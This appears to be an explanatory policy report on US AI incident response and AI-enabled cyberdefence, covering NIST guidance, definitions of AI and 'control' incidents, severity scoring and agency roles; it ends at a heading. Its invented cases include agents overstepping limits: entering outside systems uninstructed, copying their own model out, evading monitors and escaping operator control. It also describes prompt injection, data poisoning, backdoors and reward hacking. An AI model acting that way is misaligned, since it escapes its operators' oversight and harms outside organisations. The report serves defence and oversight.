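# AI incident response and AI-enabled cyberdefence in national security policy

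## What AI incident response and AI-enabled cyberdefence mean

Incident response is the work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from harmful events in computer systems. Banks, hospitals, water companies and government departments have done this work for decades, mostly against human intruders and their malicious software. AI incident response extends it to events in which an AI system is attacked, fails or acts without authorisation. AI-enabled cyberdefence is the use of AI to protect networks and to find and repair flaws in software.

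AI incident response and AI-enabled cyberdefence are hard to keep apart in practice. When a security team adopts an AI tool to watch its network, it also adds a system that an attacker can deceive or that can fail by itself, and the team will have to respond when that happens. In July 2025 the White House issued America's AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended federal actions. It wanted AI worked into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices", so that critical services suffer as little as possible if an AI system fails. Two officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines, later quoted this aim to a workshop (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The plan builds on a discipline that security staff already practise, as does most of the later US guidance.

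### The agencies and the term "super intelligence"

Three federal bodies recur in the US documents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure (services such as power, water, hospitals and banks whose failure would harm the country). NIST's AI centre evaluates advanced models and helps write guidelines for them. It was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps secure military and intelligence systems.

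NIST's centre has a new name because of an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that the order directed federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Trump made the change because he considers the new term more accurate. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

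"Superintelligence" already had a meaning among AI developers, who generally use it for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. In federal usage, "super intelligence" now covers a modest forecasting program as well as the most capable model in the world. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing legal definitions still stand and that Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. That period ended on 28 November.

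Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Some still write "AI", as Giella found, while NIST has renamed even its work from before the order. Its staff spoke about "AI incident management" at a workshop in May 2026, but in November the agency announced the workshop's report as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Anyone searching the federal record therefore has to use both terms. An "SI agent" in a US guideline is an AI agent, meaning an AI model joined to software tools that let it take actions towards a goal.

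### The incident response cycle

The standard US guide to incident response is NIST Special Publication 800-61. NIST first issued it in 2004 to help organisations set up a response team from scratch, as Nelson (2026) recounts in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The 2012 edition set out a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the last phase, the team wrote up what had gone wrong and used its findings in the next round of preparation.

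NIST dropped that circular model in the third revision, which it published on 3 April 2025. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that incidents around 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually deal with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat incident response as a separate activity with its own staff. Incidents are now frequent and do far more damage, and recovery can take weeks or months. An organisation that waits until recovery is complete to apply what it has learned may suffer the same attack again in the meantime.

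The new cycle takes its structure from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk that divides the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. To illustrate these functions, suppose an intruder enters a water utility's business network, steals login details and uses them to order industrial equipment to shut down. Nelson and colleagues include this type of attack among their examples of incidents.

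Long before the attack, the utility's directors decided who may take a pumping station offline (govern). Its engineers listed the pumps, controllers and user accounts and worked out what could go wrong with each (identify). They also added safeguards, such as separate logins for the office network and the pump controls (protect). At three one morning, a monitoring tool shows a manager's account sending commands to the pumps, and an analyst rings the manager and learns that the manager was asleep (detect). The team disables the account, cuts the link between the two networks and tells those who need to know (respond). It then reloads the controllers from clean copies, checks them and restarts the pumps (recover).

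Only the detect, respond and recover functions count as incident response. Govern, identify and protect cover everyday risk management, which continues whether or not an incident has occurred. Nelson and colleagues place improvement between these two layers, although it is formally a category within the identify function. Staff add lessons from any stage to improvement as soon as they learn them, and use them to adjust all six functions. Before the water utility's pumps had restarted, its engineers would ask how an office account could reach them, and they would close the same path at the other stations that night.

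Nelson and colleagues map the old phases to the new functions as follows.

| Phase in the 2012 cycle | Functions in the 2025 cycle |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, identify, protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, plus improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and recover, plus improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

The revision deliberately gives little detail on technique, on the grounds that methods change too fast and differ too much between organisations to be captured in one fixed publication. Instead, it rates each outcome in the Framework as high, medium or low in importance for incident response, and adds recommendations to some. A written incident response policy, for instance, is rated high. Organisations may use a different cycle if it suits them better. NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems, broadly those of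 the military and the intelligence agencies, unless the officials in charge of those systems approve.

Incident response also involves more people than it did in 2012. Specialist incident handlers once did nearly everything, but Nelson and colleagues now include senior leaders, who may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service, as well as lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems. Outside suppliers often do part of the work, and their contracts have to make clear what they may do without being asked, such as switching off a service to contain an attack. When an organisation rents an AI model, the developer becomes another such supplier, and may hold records of the model's behaviour that the customer cannot see.

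NIST has not settled whether this cycle is good enough for AI. At a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, Nelson, the lead author of the revision, noted that it does not assume defenders use AI, and asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. Raunak and Cihon asked whether AI incidents differ from those the cycle already covers. In November, NIST listed an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work.

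Newer guidance exists for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies clearly draw on the 2025 cycle and cite the Framework's outcomes throughout. They combine govern, identify and protect into the prepare stage, and make reporting a separate stage, whereas Nelson and colleagues treat it as part of detecting, responding and recovering.

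### Three roles of AI in security

AI can be the target of a cyberattack, a tool for defending against one or a tool for carrying one out. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to these three roles. It divides the guidance into three areas: Secure, for protecting AI systems; Defend, for using AI in defence; and Thwart, for resisting attackers who use AI. The profile does not define AI and uses the term in its broadest sense, covering everything from large language models to search engines and programs that spot anomalies.

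Secure covers the AI system, its training data, its suppliers and the other systems it relies on. An AI system needs extra attention because its behaviour depends more on context than that of ordinary software and is harder to predict, so its flaws are harder to find and confirm. Some flaws are also hard to fix because they lie in the model itself or in its training data. Suppose the water utility uses a model to forecast demand and schedule its pumps. An attacker could corrupt the past readings the model learns from, a technique called data poisoning, and leave a district short of water every morning without tampering with the pumps themselves.

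Megas and colleagues' Defend category includes jobs such as sifting a network's many alerts for the serious ones and suggesting what to do during an attack. Some security teams are experimenting with groups of AI agents that act against an intrusion and check one another's work. At the water utility, an AI tool might go through a night's 10,000 alerts, put the manager's odd login at the top of the list and recommend that the analyst disable the account. Megas and colleagues describe the field as fast-moving and say organisations will have to keep judging whether the tools are mature enough for their needs.

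Thwart concerns attacks in which the adversary uses AI. Megas and colleagues distinguish these attacks by their speed and scale, how easy they are to launch, and AI's ability to adapt during them. AI also helps attackers who have little skill. An intruder targeting the water utility might use AI agents to search for exposed equipment and carry out each stage of the break-in faster than the night shift can follow, even if the utility has no AI of its own. CISA already treats the problem as current. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on the agency's new defensive guidance for government bodies and critical infrastructure that face such attacks.

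One AI system can have two of these roles at once. The tool that sorts the utility's alerts defends the network, but someone also has to secure the tool itself. An attacker could make the tool ignore the intrusion by hiding instructions in a log entry that it will read, a technique called prompt injection. Megas and colleagues therefore recommend human checks on defensive AI, along with confidence thresholds that show when its output is reliable enough to act on.

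The division also affects what an organisation does first. Megas and colleagues propose a priority under each heading, from 1 (most urgent) to 3, for each of the Framework's 106 detailed outcomes. Understanding legal and privacy duties gets a 1 under Defend and a 3 under the other two headings, because a defensive AI tool reads logs and other sensitive data. Deciding how much risk to tolerate gets a 1 under Thwart and a 2 under the others, because AI-enabled threats may require a new decision. Megas and colleagues call the ratings subjective and base them on field observation and expert opinion.

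Other officials, even within NIST, categorise AI's roles differently. Nelson describes AI as a victim, a deceiver or a force-multiplier, and both attackers and defenders can use it in the last two roles. As a deceiver, AI might write convincing fraudulent emails for an attacker or run a decoy system that lures intruders for a defender. Nelson put deception outside the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident that NIST shares with CISA. That definition requires someone to compromise an AI system or something that depends on it, so using AI in an attack does not by itself make the attack an AI incident under the definition.

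The threefold division also has no obvious place for an AI agent that oversteps its limits when nobody is attacking it. NIST, NSA and CISA treat such events separately in their October 2026 guidance because the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. This omission looks like the biggest gap in the Profile's scheme, but it is understandable because Megas and colleagues covered only cybersecurity.

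NIST released the Profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them in a fuller public draft. The project page now uses the name NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, in line with the September order, and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". Megas and colleagues warned that the Profile could change significantly before the final version. For now, it is good evidence of how officials think about AI and security, but too provisional to be a strong basis for judging whether an organisation has done enough.

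### The main US documents

Executive orders and national security memoranda instruct federal agencies. They are not statutes, and a later president can withdraw them, as Trump did with both documents in this list from Joe Biden's presidency.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, a broad order on the safe and secure development of AI.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issues NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence.
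- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on returning to office.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) counts as nearly a hundred federal actions, incident response among them.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on AI-enabled defence and voluntary government access to advanced models.
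- June 2026: Trump replaces NSM-25 with a new memorandum, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).
- 16 October 2026: NIST, the NSA and CISA publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause during training and testing.

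## Deciding what counts as an AI incident and how serious it is

US agencies have defined AI incidents three times since the start of 2025, and an event that counts under one definition may not count under another. The choice of definition determines which team handles the event and whether it appears in any statistics.

### Three official definitions

CISA's definition came first, in a 2025 playbook on sharing information about threats to AI. It covers any event that "actually or imminently" endangers an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". The definition extends to systems that the AI enables or creates, and to information stored on any of these systems. Security staff have long classified harm to computers by these three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read what a system holds, integrity means that nobody has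 tampered with it, and availability means that it works when people need it.

The playbook's definition closely follows the federal law on government information security, as quoted in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in force since April 2017. But the law also counts a violation of security or acceptable use policies as an incident, and the playbook's definition does not. This difference matters for AI agents because an agent can break its operator's rules without damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability.

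In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories to NIST's workshop. The first, "AI under attack", uses the playbook's definition and covers events in which the AI system is the target. Their examples include data poisoning, prompt injection, model theft, tampering with a supplier's components, and attempts to infer the contents of a model's training data from its answers.

The other category, AI-induced incidents, covers harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Someone might misuse a model to help make a bioweapon, or a state might run a hacking campaign through several accounts with an AI provider. Malfunctions include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

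NIST planned a workstream for each category. One would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI, and the other would write recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. By November, NIST had added "unintended actions" to the causes of harm in the second category, which gives agents that overstep their limits a clearer place in the scheme.

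In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must set the scope of the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify without harming anyone, reaching beyond the operator's network or involving hacking. For example, an agent may cause a control incident by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

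The same guidance defines a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, staff might discover that a test agent has had a working password to the payroll system for a week but has never used it. The agencies want such cases recorded because they can expose weak controls.

### Five cases under the three definitions

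The table applies each definition to five invented cases.

| Case | CISA playbook (2025) | NIST categories (May 2026) | Control incident (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons a model's training data | Yes, integrity | AI under attack | Not primarily, if the attacker planted the behaviour |
| A thief copies a model | Yes, confidentiality | AI under attack | No, because no agent acted |
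| Prompt injection hijacks an agent | Yes, usually integrity | AI under attack | Not primarily, because someone instructed the agent |
| An agent enters an outside company's system uninstructed | Doubtful | AI-induced, if it causes harm | Yes |
| A hospital chatbot recommends a wrong dose | No, if nobody tampered with it | AI-induced, if it harms a patient | No, because the chatbot broke no limit on its task |

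The poisoned model is the easiest case. It fits the playbook and the "AI under attack" category. Many poisoned models, such as one that only forecasts water demand, fall outside the October definition because they are not agents and take no actions of their own.

How a model is stolen affects how the incident is classified. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they list a threat actor training an uncensored copy of a model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, under misuse. The developer may lose much the same thing either way, yet the method determines which of NIST's two workstreams covers the loss. If an agent copied its own model out of the company without being told to, that would be a control incident and would also compromise the model's confidentiality.

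The agent that enters an outside company's system shows most clearly why the agencies needed a new definition. The playbook's wording fits this case badly, because nobody has compromised the AI system and the AI system did not enable or create the outside company's network. The outside company has had an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the agent's operator has had a control incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA say can cause a cybersecurity incident elsewhere. The two organisations can therefore correctly record the same event under different names.

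At the hospital, a wrong dose is a malfunction, and if it injures a patient it meets NIST's definition of an AI-induced incident. An outage caused by a faulty software update is harder to classify. The hospital has lost availability of the chatbot, but it is unclear whether that happened "without lawful authority" when the hospital's own staff installed the update. Raunak and Cihon avoid this problem by describing their cybersecurity category as adversarial compromise, a condition the playbook's definition does not state.

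### Why a hijacked agent counts as "instructed"

Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to book travel. The agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and sends the minister's diary to a stranger. The ministry never asked for this and the agent has broken the ministry's limits, so most people would call the action uninstructed.

NIST, NSA and CISA use "uninstructed" differently, applying it only to actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed. Because the stranger directed this action, the agencies would count it as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model that someone has deliberately backdoored by giving it a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers.

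The distinction depends on where the harm begins. A control incident begins with the AI system itself, but in this case an attacker targeted the ministry's agent. The ministry's staff need to find out how the instructions got in, who wrote them and what else that person reached. If the agent had sent the diary without outside prompting, there would be no attacker to find, and staff would need to ask why the agent did it and whether it would do it again. Excluding hijacked agents from the count of control incidents also gives developers a more accurate measure of how often agents overstep on their own.

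That is a sound way to sort cases after an investigation but a poor one at the start, because the label depends on the cause, and the team that first sees the diary leave the building may not know the cause. AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026). CISA had a similar problem with ordinary incidents and moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that federal agencies could give notice sooner. It also lets them enter the attack method as "unknown". An organisation that runs AI agents would be wise to do the same, and to investigate both possibilities until the evidence rules one out.

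Some events will have both causes. An agent might follow a hidden instruction to provide one file, then take further steps that nobody requested. The agencies' phrase "primary cause" allows for such cases but does not specify how a responder should divide the blame.

### Events that fall between the definitions

The most serious gap concerns malfunctions that someone catches in time. Suppose the hospital chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose and a pharmacist notices. The hospital could learn as much from this error as from one that killed someone, but the error has no official name. The playbook can cover an attack that almost succeeds, because it includes the word "imminently", but this was not an attack. NIST's category of AI-induced incidents requires harm, and none occurred. The October definition of a near-miss covers only events that could have become control incidents, such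 as an agent almost overstepping.

The October definition also gives an odd result for requests from ordinary users. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, and the agent pays it. Read literally, the definition treats the payment as uninstructed even though the customer asked for it, because the customer is neither the operator nor an adversarial source. Only the word "significant" would keep thousands of such refunds from counting as control incidents, and the agencies' definition sets no threshold for it.

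The playbook's definition excludes AI that serves only as the attacker's tool, but Raunak and Cihon's misuse category includes it when the attack causes harm. A power company under such an attack would still use its ordinary cybersecurity plan, since no AI system of its own has failed. The misuse category is more helpful to the AI provider whose accounts the attacker used, because the provider can close those accounts and search its records for similar ones.

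### Broad and narrow definitions

Brennen offers a much broader definition than any of the federal ones. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. In the firm's guidebook, an AI incident is an event that arises from undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system and causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. The event may be intentional or unintentional, and the harm may be direct or indirect. Because the definition includes potential harm, it would cover the overdose that the pharmacist caught.

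Some historical evidence supports looking beyond attacks. In 2021, In-Q-Tel worked with BNH.AI, a law firm that specialised in AI, to analyse 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. They found that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. These failures included discrimination, user error, unauthorised decisions and data drift, in which the world changes until a model's training data no longer describes it.

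The figure is a poor guide to today's proportions. In-Q-Tel drew on incidents reported in the media, and journalists are more likely to hear about a discriminatory algorithm than about a stolen model, whose owner may not know of the theft. The sample also ends before companies began to give AI agents wide access to their systems. Even so, a definition limited to attacks would have excluded nearly every failure in the collection.

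The main argument for a narrower definition is that staff have limited attention. If the hospital's chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it produces 20 undesirable outputs a day, many with some potential for harm. Staff who must write up every one will soon stop reading them. Broad definitions also make comparisons misleading. If one hospital logs every slip and its neighbour logs only injuries, the more careful hospital will look more dangerous. Finally, a legal duty to report needs a boundary that a tired manager can apply quickly.

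How broadly to define an AI incident depends largely on what the label triggers. Adding a line to a hospital's own log takes little effort, so the hospital can include caught errors and minor oversteps. A call to a regulator or an order to shut down a service has much larger consequences and warrants a narrower test. CISA already works roughly this way. Federal agencies must report incidents that may have compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they may choose to report events found not to have done so. This arrangement seems right for AI as well, but it requires a way to tell serious log entries from trivial ones.

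### Scoring severity

No shared scale exists yet for the severity of control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA say that severity may depend on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, but they leave severity scores to future work. For now, they ask each organisation to set its own scoring for control incidents and near-misses, so two developers could grade the same behaviour very differently.

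CISA scores ordinary cyber incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which uses the eight attributes listed in the table below. According to Cyber Policy Portal's *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, analysts choose an answer for each attribute, and each answer carries a score. They multiply each score by the attribute's weight and add the results to get a total between 0 and 100.

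The total places the incident at one of seven priority levels. The lowest is for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events. "Low" means an incident is unlikely to affect public health, national security or the other interests on CISA's list, and "high" means it will probably have a demonstrable effect on them. An "emergency" poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, the stability of the national government or people's lives. The priority affects how urgently officials act, what help they offer and whether they recommend telling senior leaders, according to a copy of CISA's description on GitHub.

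US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its settings are notional and differ from those officials use. The following example therefore uses the official attributes and method with invented weights and scores.

Suppose a software company is testing an AI agent. Without being told to, the agent enters the office network of a city's water utility, copies confidential supplier contracts and does nothing more.

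| Attribute | Analysts' answer | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | No impact to services | 0.20 | 10 | 2 |
| Observed activity | Presence inside the network | 0.10 | 60 | 6 |
| Location of activity | Business network | 0.15 | 20 | 3 |
| Actor characterisation | Not known | 0.10 | 30 | 3 |
| Information impact | Proprietary information breach | 0.15 | 40 | 6 |
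| Recoverability | Predictable, with existing resources | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Many other sectors need water | 0.10 | 70 | 7 |
| Potential impact | Moderate, one city's supply | 0.10 | 40 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **32** |

A total of 32 seems reasonable for the utility, which has lost some contracts but kept its pumps running. If the agent had stopped the pumps, functional impact might score 100, location 90 and observed activity 100, raising the total to 64.5. The score rises sharply with damage and with how close an intruder gets to critical equipment, as it should.

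The total for the stolen contracts would still be 32 if the agent had evaded its monitoring, the software company could not stop it, and 500 copies were running for other customers. Recoverability measures the time and resources the utility needs to recover, not whether the developer has regained control of the agent. Potential impact is an estimate of what the country would lose if the utility stopped working altogether, and it does not account for where else the agent is running or what it can do.

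Actor characterisation causes a different problem. CISA's analysts fill in the type of actor if they know it, but an agent that nobody directed is hard to classify. Treating it as a harmless accident and scoring it 0 would lower the total to 29, while treating it as a skilled intruder and scoring it 80 would make the total 37. The eight-point difference would come entirely from how the analysts classified the agent.

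CISA's list of attack methods is no more helpful. The closest entry is "improper usage", in which an authorised user breaks the organisation's acceptable use policy. That fits fairly well when an agent misbehaves inside its own company, but the utility never authorised this agent.

A single model can also cause trouble in many places at once. If the 500 copies each entered a different company and took a few contracts, CISA could receive 500 reports that each scored around 32. The security company LIFARS (2018) noted that NCISS did not account for multiple simultaneous compromises and that people would have to make the adjustment. Cyber Policy Portal says the US approach also assesses whether incidents are connected and how to combine them into a campaign. Both accounts can be true if analysts score each incident separately and then use their judgement to link them. With AI agents, analysts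 would need to know that the same model caused every incident, and the victims may have no way to find that out.

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body, grades cyber events from 1 to 5 by the number of organisations affected and the money lost. IT Brew (2025) reports that an event is a category 5 if it affects more than 136,000 organisations and costs over £5 billion. A committee of experts makes the final decision using polling, incident data and other evidence. This scale would suit a fault in a popular AI model that disrupted thousands of businesses on one day. But the grade comes only after the event, as the lawyer Ian Birdsey pointed out, so it cannot be used to decide whom to alert during one. The scale would also miss an AI agent that escaped its operator's control without causing financial loss.

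An organisation that has to write its own scale could keep an NCISS-style score for damage and add a separate rating for loss of control. The second rating could reflect whether the agent evaded monitoring, how long staff took to stop it and how many other copies could behave the same way. An agent that evaded its monitors on a sealed test network would rate near zero for damage and high for loss of control. The organisation should report the two ratings side by side, because averaging them would make that event look moderate.

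## Assigning responsibility among agencies and companies

When someone else's AI agent breaks into a water utility, the utility could call several federal agencies. CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure, the FBI investigates computer crime, CAISI knows how AI models behave, and the NSA may know whether a foreign state was involved. Only the agent's developer can switch off every copy of it. If nobody has decided in advance who leads, the utility may spend the first hours explaining the break-in to four agencies while the agent is still running.

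The US government has been settling this in pieces since July 2025, in documents of very different legal weight.

### The Action Plan's eight assignments

Three security sections of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommend eight actions in total. They assign most of the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which is CISA's parent department; NIST and its AI centre (then called CAISI); the Department of Defense; and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

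| Section | Action | Lead | Working with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Set up an information-sharing centre for AI threats, the AI-ISAC | DHS | CAISI, Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Critical infrastructure | Give companies guidance on AI-specific flaws and threats, and keep it current | DHS | Nobody named |
| Critical infrastructure | Pass AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies on to companies, through existing channels | Nobody named | Federal agencies |
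| Secure-by-design AI | Keep refining the military's frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI | Department of Defense | NIST, ODNI |
| Secure-by-design AI | Publish an intelligence standard on AI assurance | ODNI | Department of Defense, CAISI |
| Incident response | Bring AI into response teams' standards, practices and equipment | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity industries |
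| Incident response | Revise CISA's response playbooks to cover AI | Nobody named | Security chiefs, AI officers, privacy officials, CAISI |
| Incident response | Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerabilities | Department of Defense, DHS, ODNI | Four White House offices |

Two of the actions have no named lead. CISA wrote the playbooks, so it would presumably revise them. No agency is the obvious one to pass on vulnerabilities, since dozens may hold them.

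Organisations in one sector, such as banking or electricity, use an ISAC to exchange information about threats. The AI-ISAC would be the first without a sector of its own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This suits the problem, because a bank, a hospital and a power company may all use the same model and be exposed to the same flaws. But members generally run the existing ISACs, whereas DHS would lead this one, and companies might be slower to share information with a government department. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Agencies were still circulating a draft memo with several options. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not build "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

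CISA's playbooks, first issued in 2021, are step-by-step procedures for civilian federal agencies. The revision would require each agency's chief information security officer to consult the agency's chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. Suppose a department's model for sorting disability claims begins to reject valid ones. The security chief can look for an intruder, but may need the AI officer to explain how the model normally behaves and whether staff could process the claims by hand for a week. The privacy official would work out whether medical records had leaked, and CAISI might have seen the same fault elsewhere. The plan does not specify who decides if they disagree, which will matter most when the security chief wants to shut the model down and the AI officer does not.

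The plan covers "fly-away kits", the portable computers, software and storage that response teams take to sites where they cannot trust the local network. NIST and CAISI are to work with industry to make the kits suitable for AI systems too. A team equipped to copy a laptop's disk may lack the tools to preserve a large model and records of its instructions and actions.

The secure-by-design section is narrower than its title suggests. Its two actions cover only military and intelligence AI, so they would not affect a developer that sells only to hospitals. The planned intelligence standard concerns assurance, meaning evidence that an AI system works as intended.

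*Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, stresses that the plan's items are proposals and rely only on tools that federal agencies already have. An agency can therefore leave any of the eight actions undone without breaking a rule, unless the president or the agency's head orders it to act. The playbook revision comes closest to a duty, because the 2021 executive order that led to the playbooks told civilian agencies to use them or show that they had something as good. The plan creates no duties for companies, so a rural water company, for example, can ignore guidance from DHS.

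### Two national security memoranda in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the defence and intelligence agencies firmer instructions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum issues orders and sets deadlines, whereas the Action Plan made recommendations.

Several of its tasks bear on security and had to be complete within 120 days, by 3 October:

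- The intelligence director, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the NSA's director were to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices. They had to coordinate with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury.
- The defence and intelligence agencies were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
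- The same agencies and the Department of Energy were to form partnerships with willing AI companies, through the NSA's AI Security Center. These could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and staging joint attacks on a company's AI to find its weaknesses.
- The federal personnel office was to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, whom agencies could call on when needed.

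The memorandum's 15 addressees do not include the Secretary of Commerce, and it does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had a part in four of the Action Plan's eight actions. This may simply be because NIST's guidelines do not normally apply to national security systems. Still, AI developers now had two federal centres with which to discuss much the same issues, the NSA's and NIST's CAISI.

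Trump's memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data in an AI system, whether caused by an attacker or a malfunction. This definition usefully joins two kinds of event that NIST planned to handle in separate workstreams. However, it fits badly when an agent performs well and leaks nothing but does something nobody asked for. Surprisingly, the term appears nowhere else in the public text, which assigns the work to no one. The classified annex that was due within 90 days may assign it.

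Another provision limits what a developer can do in an emergency. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to stop a supplier from withdrawing a system in wartime. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault would normally pull the model from every customer at once, and it would need the government's approval before doing so for these customers. The government would be responsible for the shutdown and would need someone able to make that decision at any hour.

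The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, and all of its provisions depend on funding.

Observers disagreed about the direction of policy. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described the memorandum and the executive order of 2 June as a turn towards caution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* described the memorandum as an instruction to adopt AI faster, with some of Biden's restrictions removed. The text supports both readings, because Trump told the same officials to adopt the newest models quickly and to ensure they could control them.

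A week later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the security of military and intelligence networks in general. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that dates from 1990, and gave the NSA's director a stronger role in overseeing those networks, as MeriTalk reported. At least one boundary is therefore clear: the NSA has the central role if the compromised AI system runs on a military or intelligence network, and CISA does if it runs in a civilian department.

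### The White House Accord and the companies' own duties

Developers took on duties of their own on 29 September 2026, when the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

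- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should also prevent models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that repairs happen.

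The arrangement resembles risk management at banks, where one group runs the controls, another checks them and outsiders check both. It makes the developer responsible for detecting and correcting a control incident, which is sensible because the developer has the logs and can shut the system down. But the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include no duty to tell a government agency or an affected outsider, so the water utility in the opening example would gain nothing directly from them.

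The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Mascellino also reports that the signatories will meet regularly to work out common safety standards, so they will help write the standards that their own auditors may use to judge them.

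How much an auditor can achieve depends on the terms of access. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports Senate testimony given in September by Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models. Painter said that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate an incident in which an OpenAI system had affected the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but confidentiality agreements stop them discussing other parts of the work. Painter also warned that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An audit is better than none even when the company chooses the auditor, controls its access and can limit what it discloses, but the auditor's approval is then weak evidence for outsiders.

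### The Super Intelligence Force

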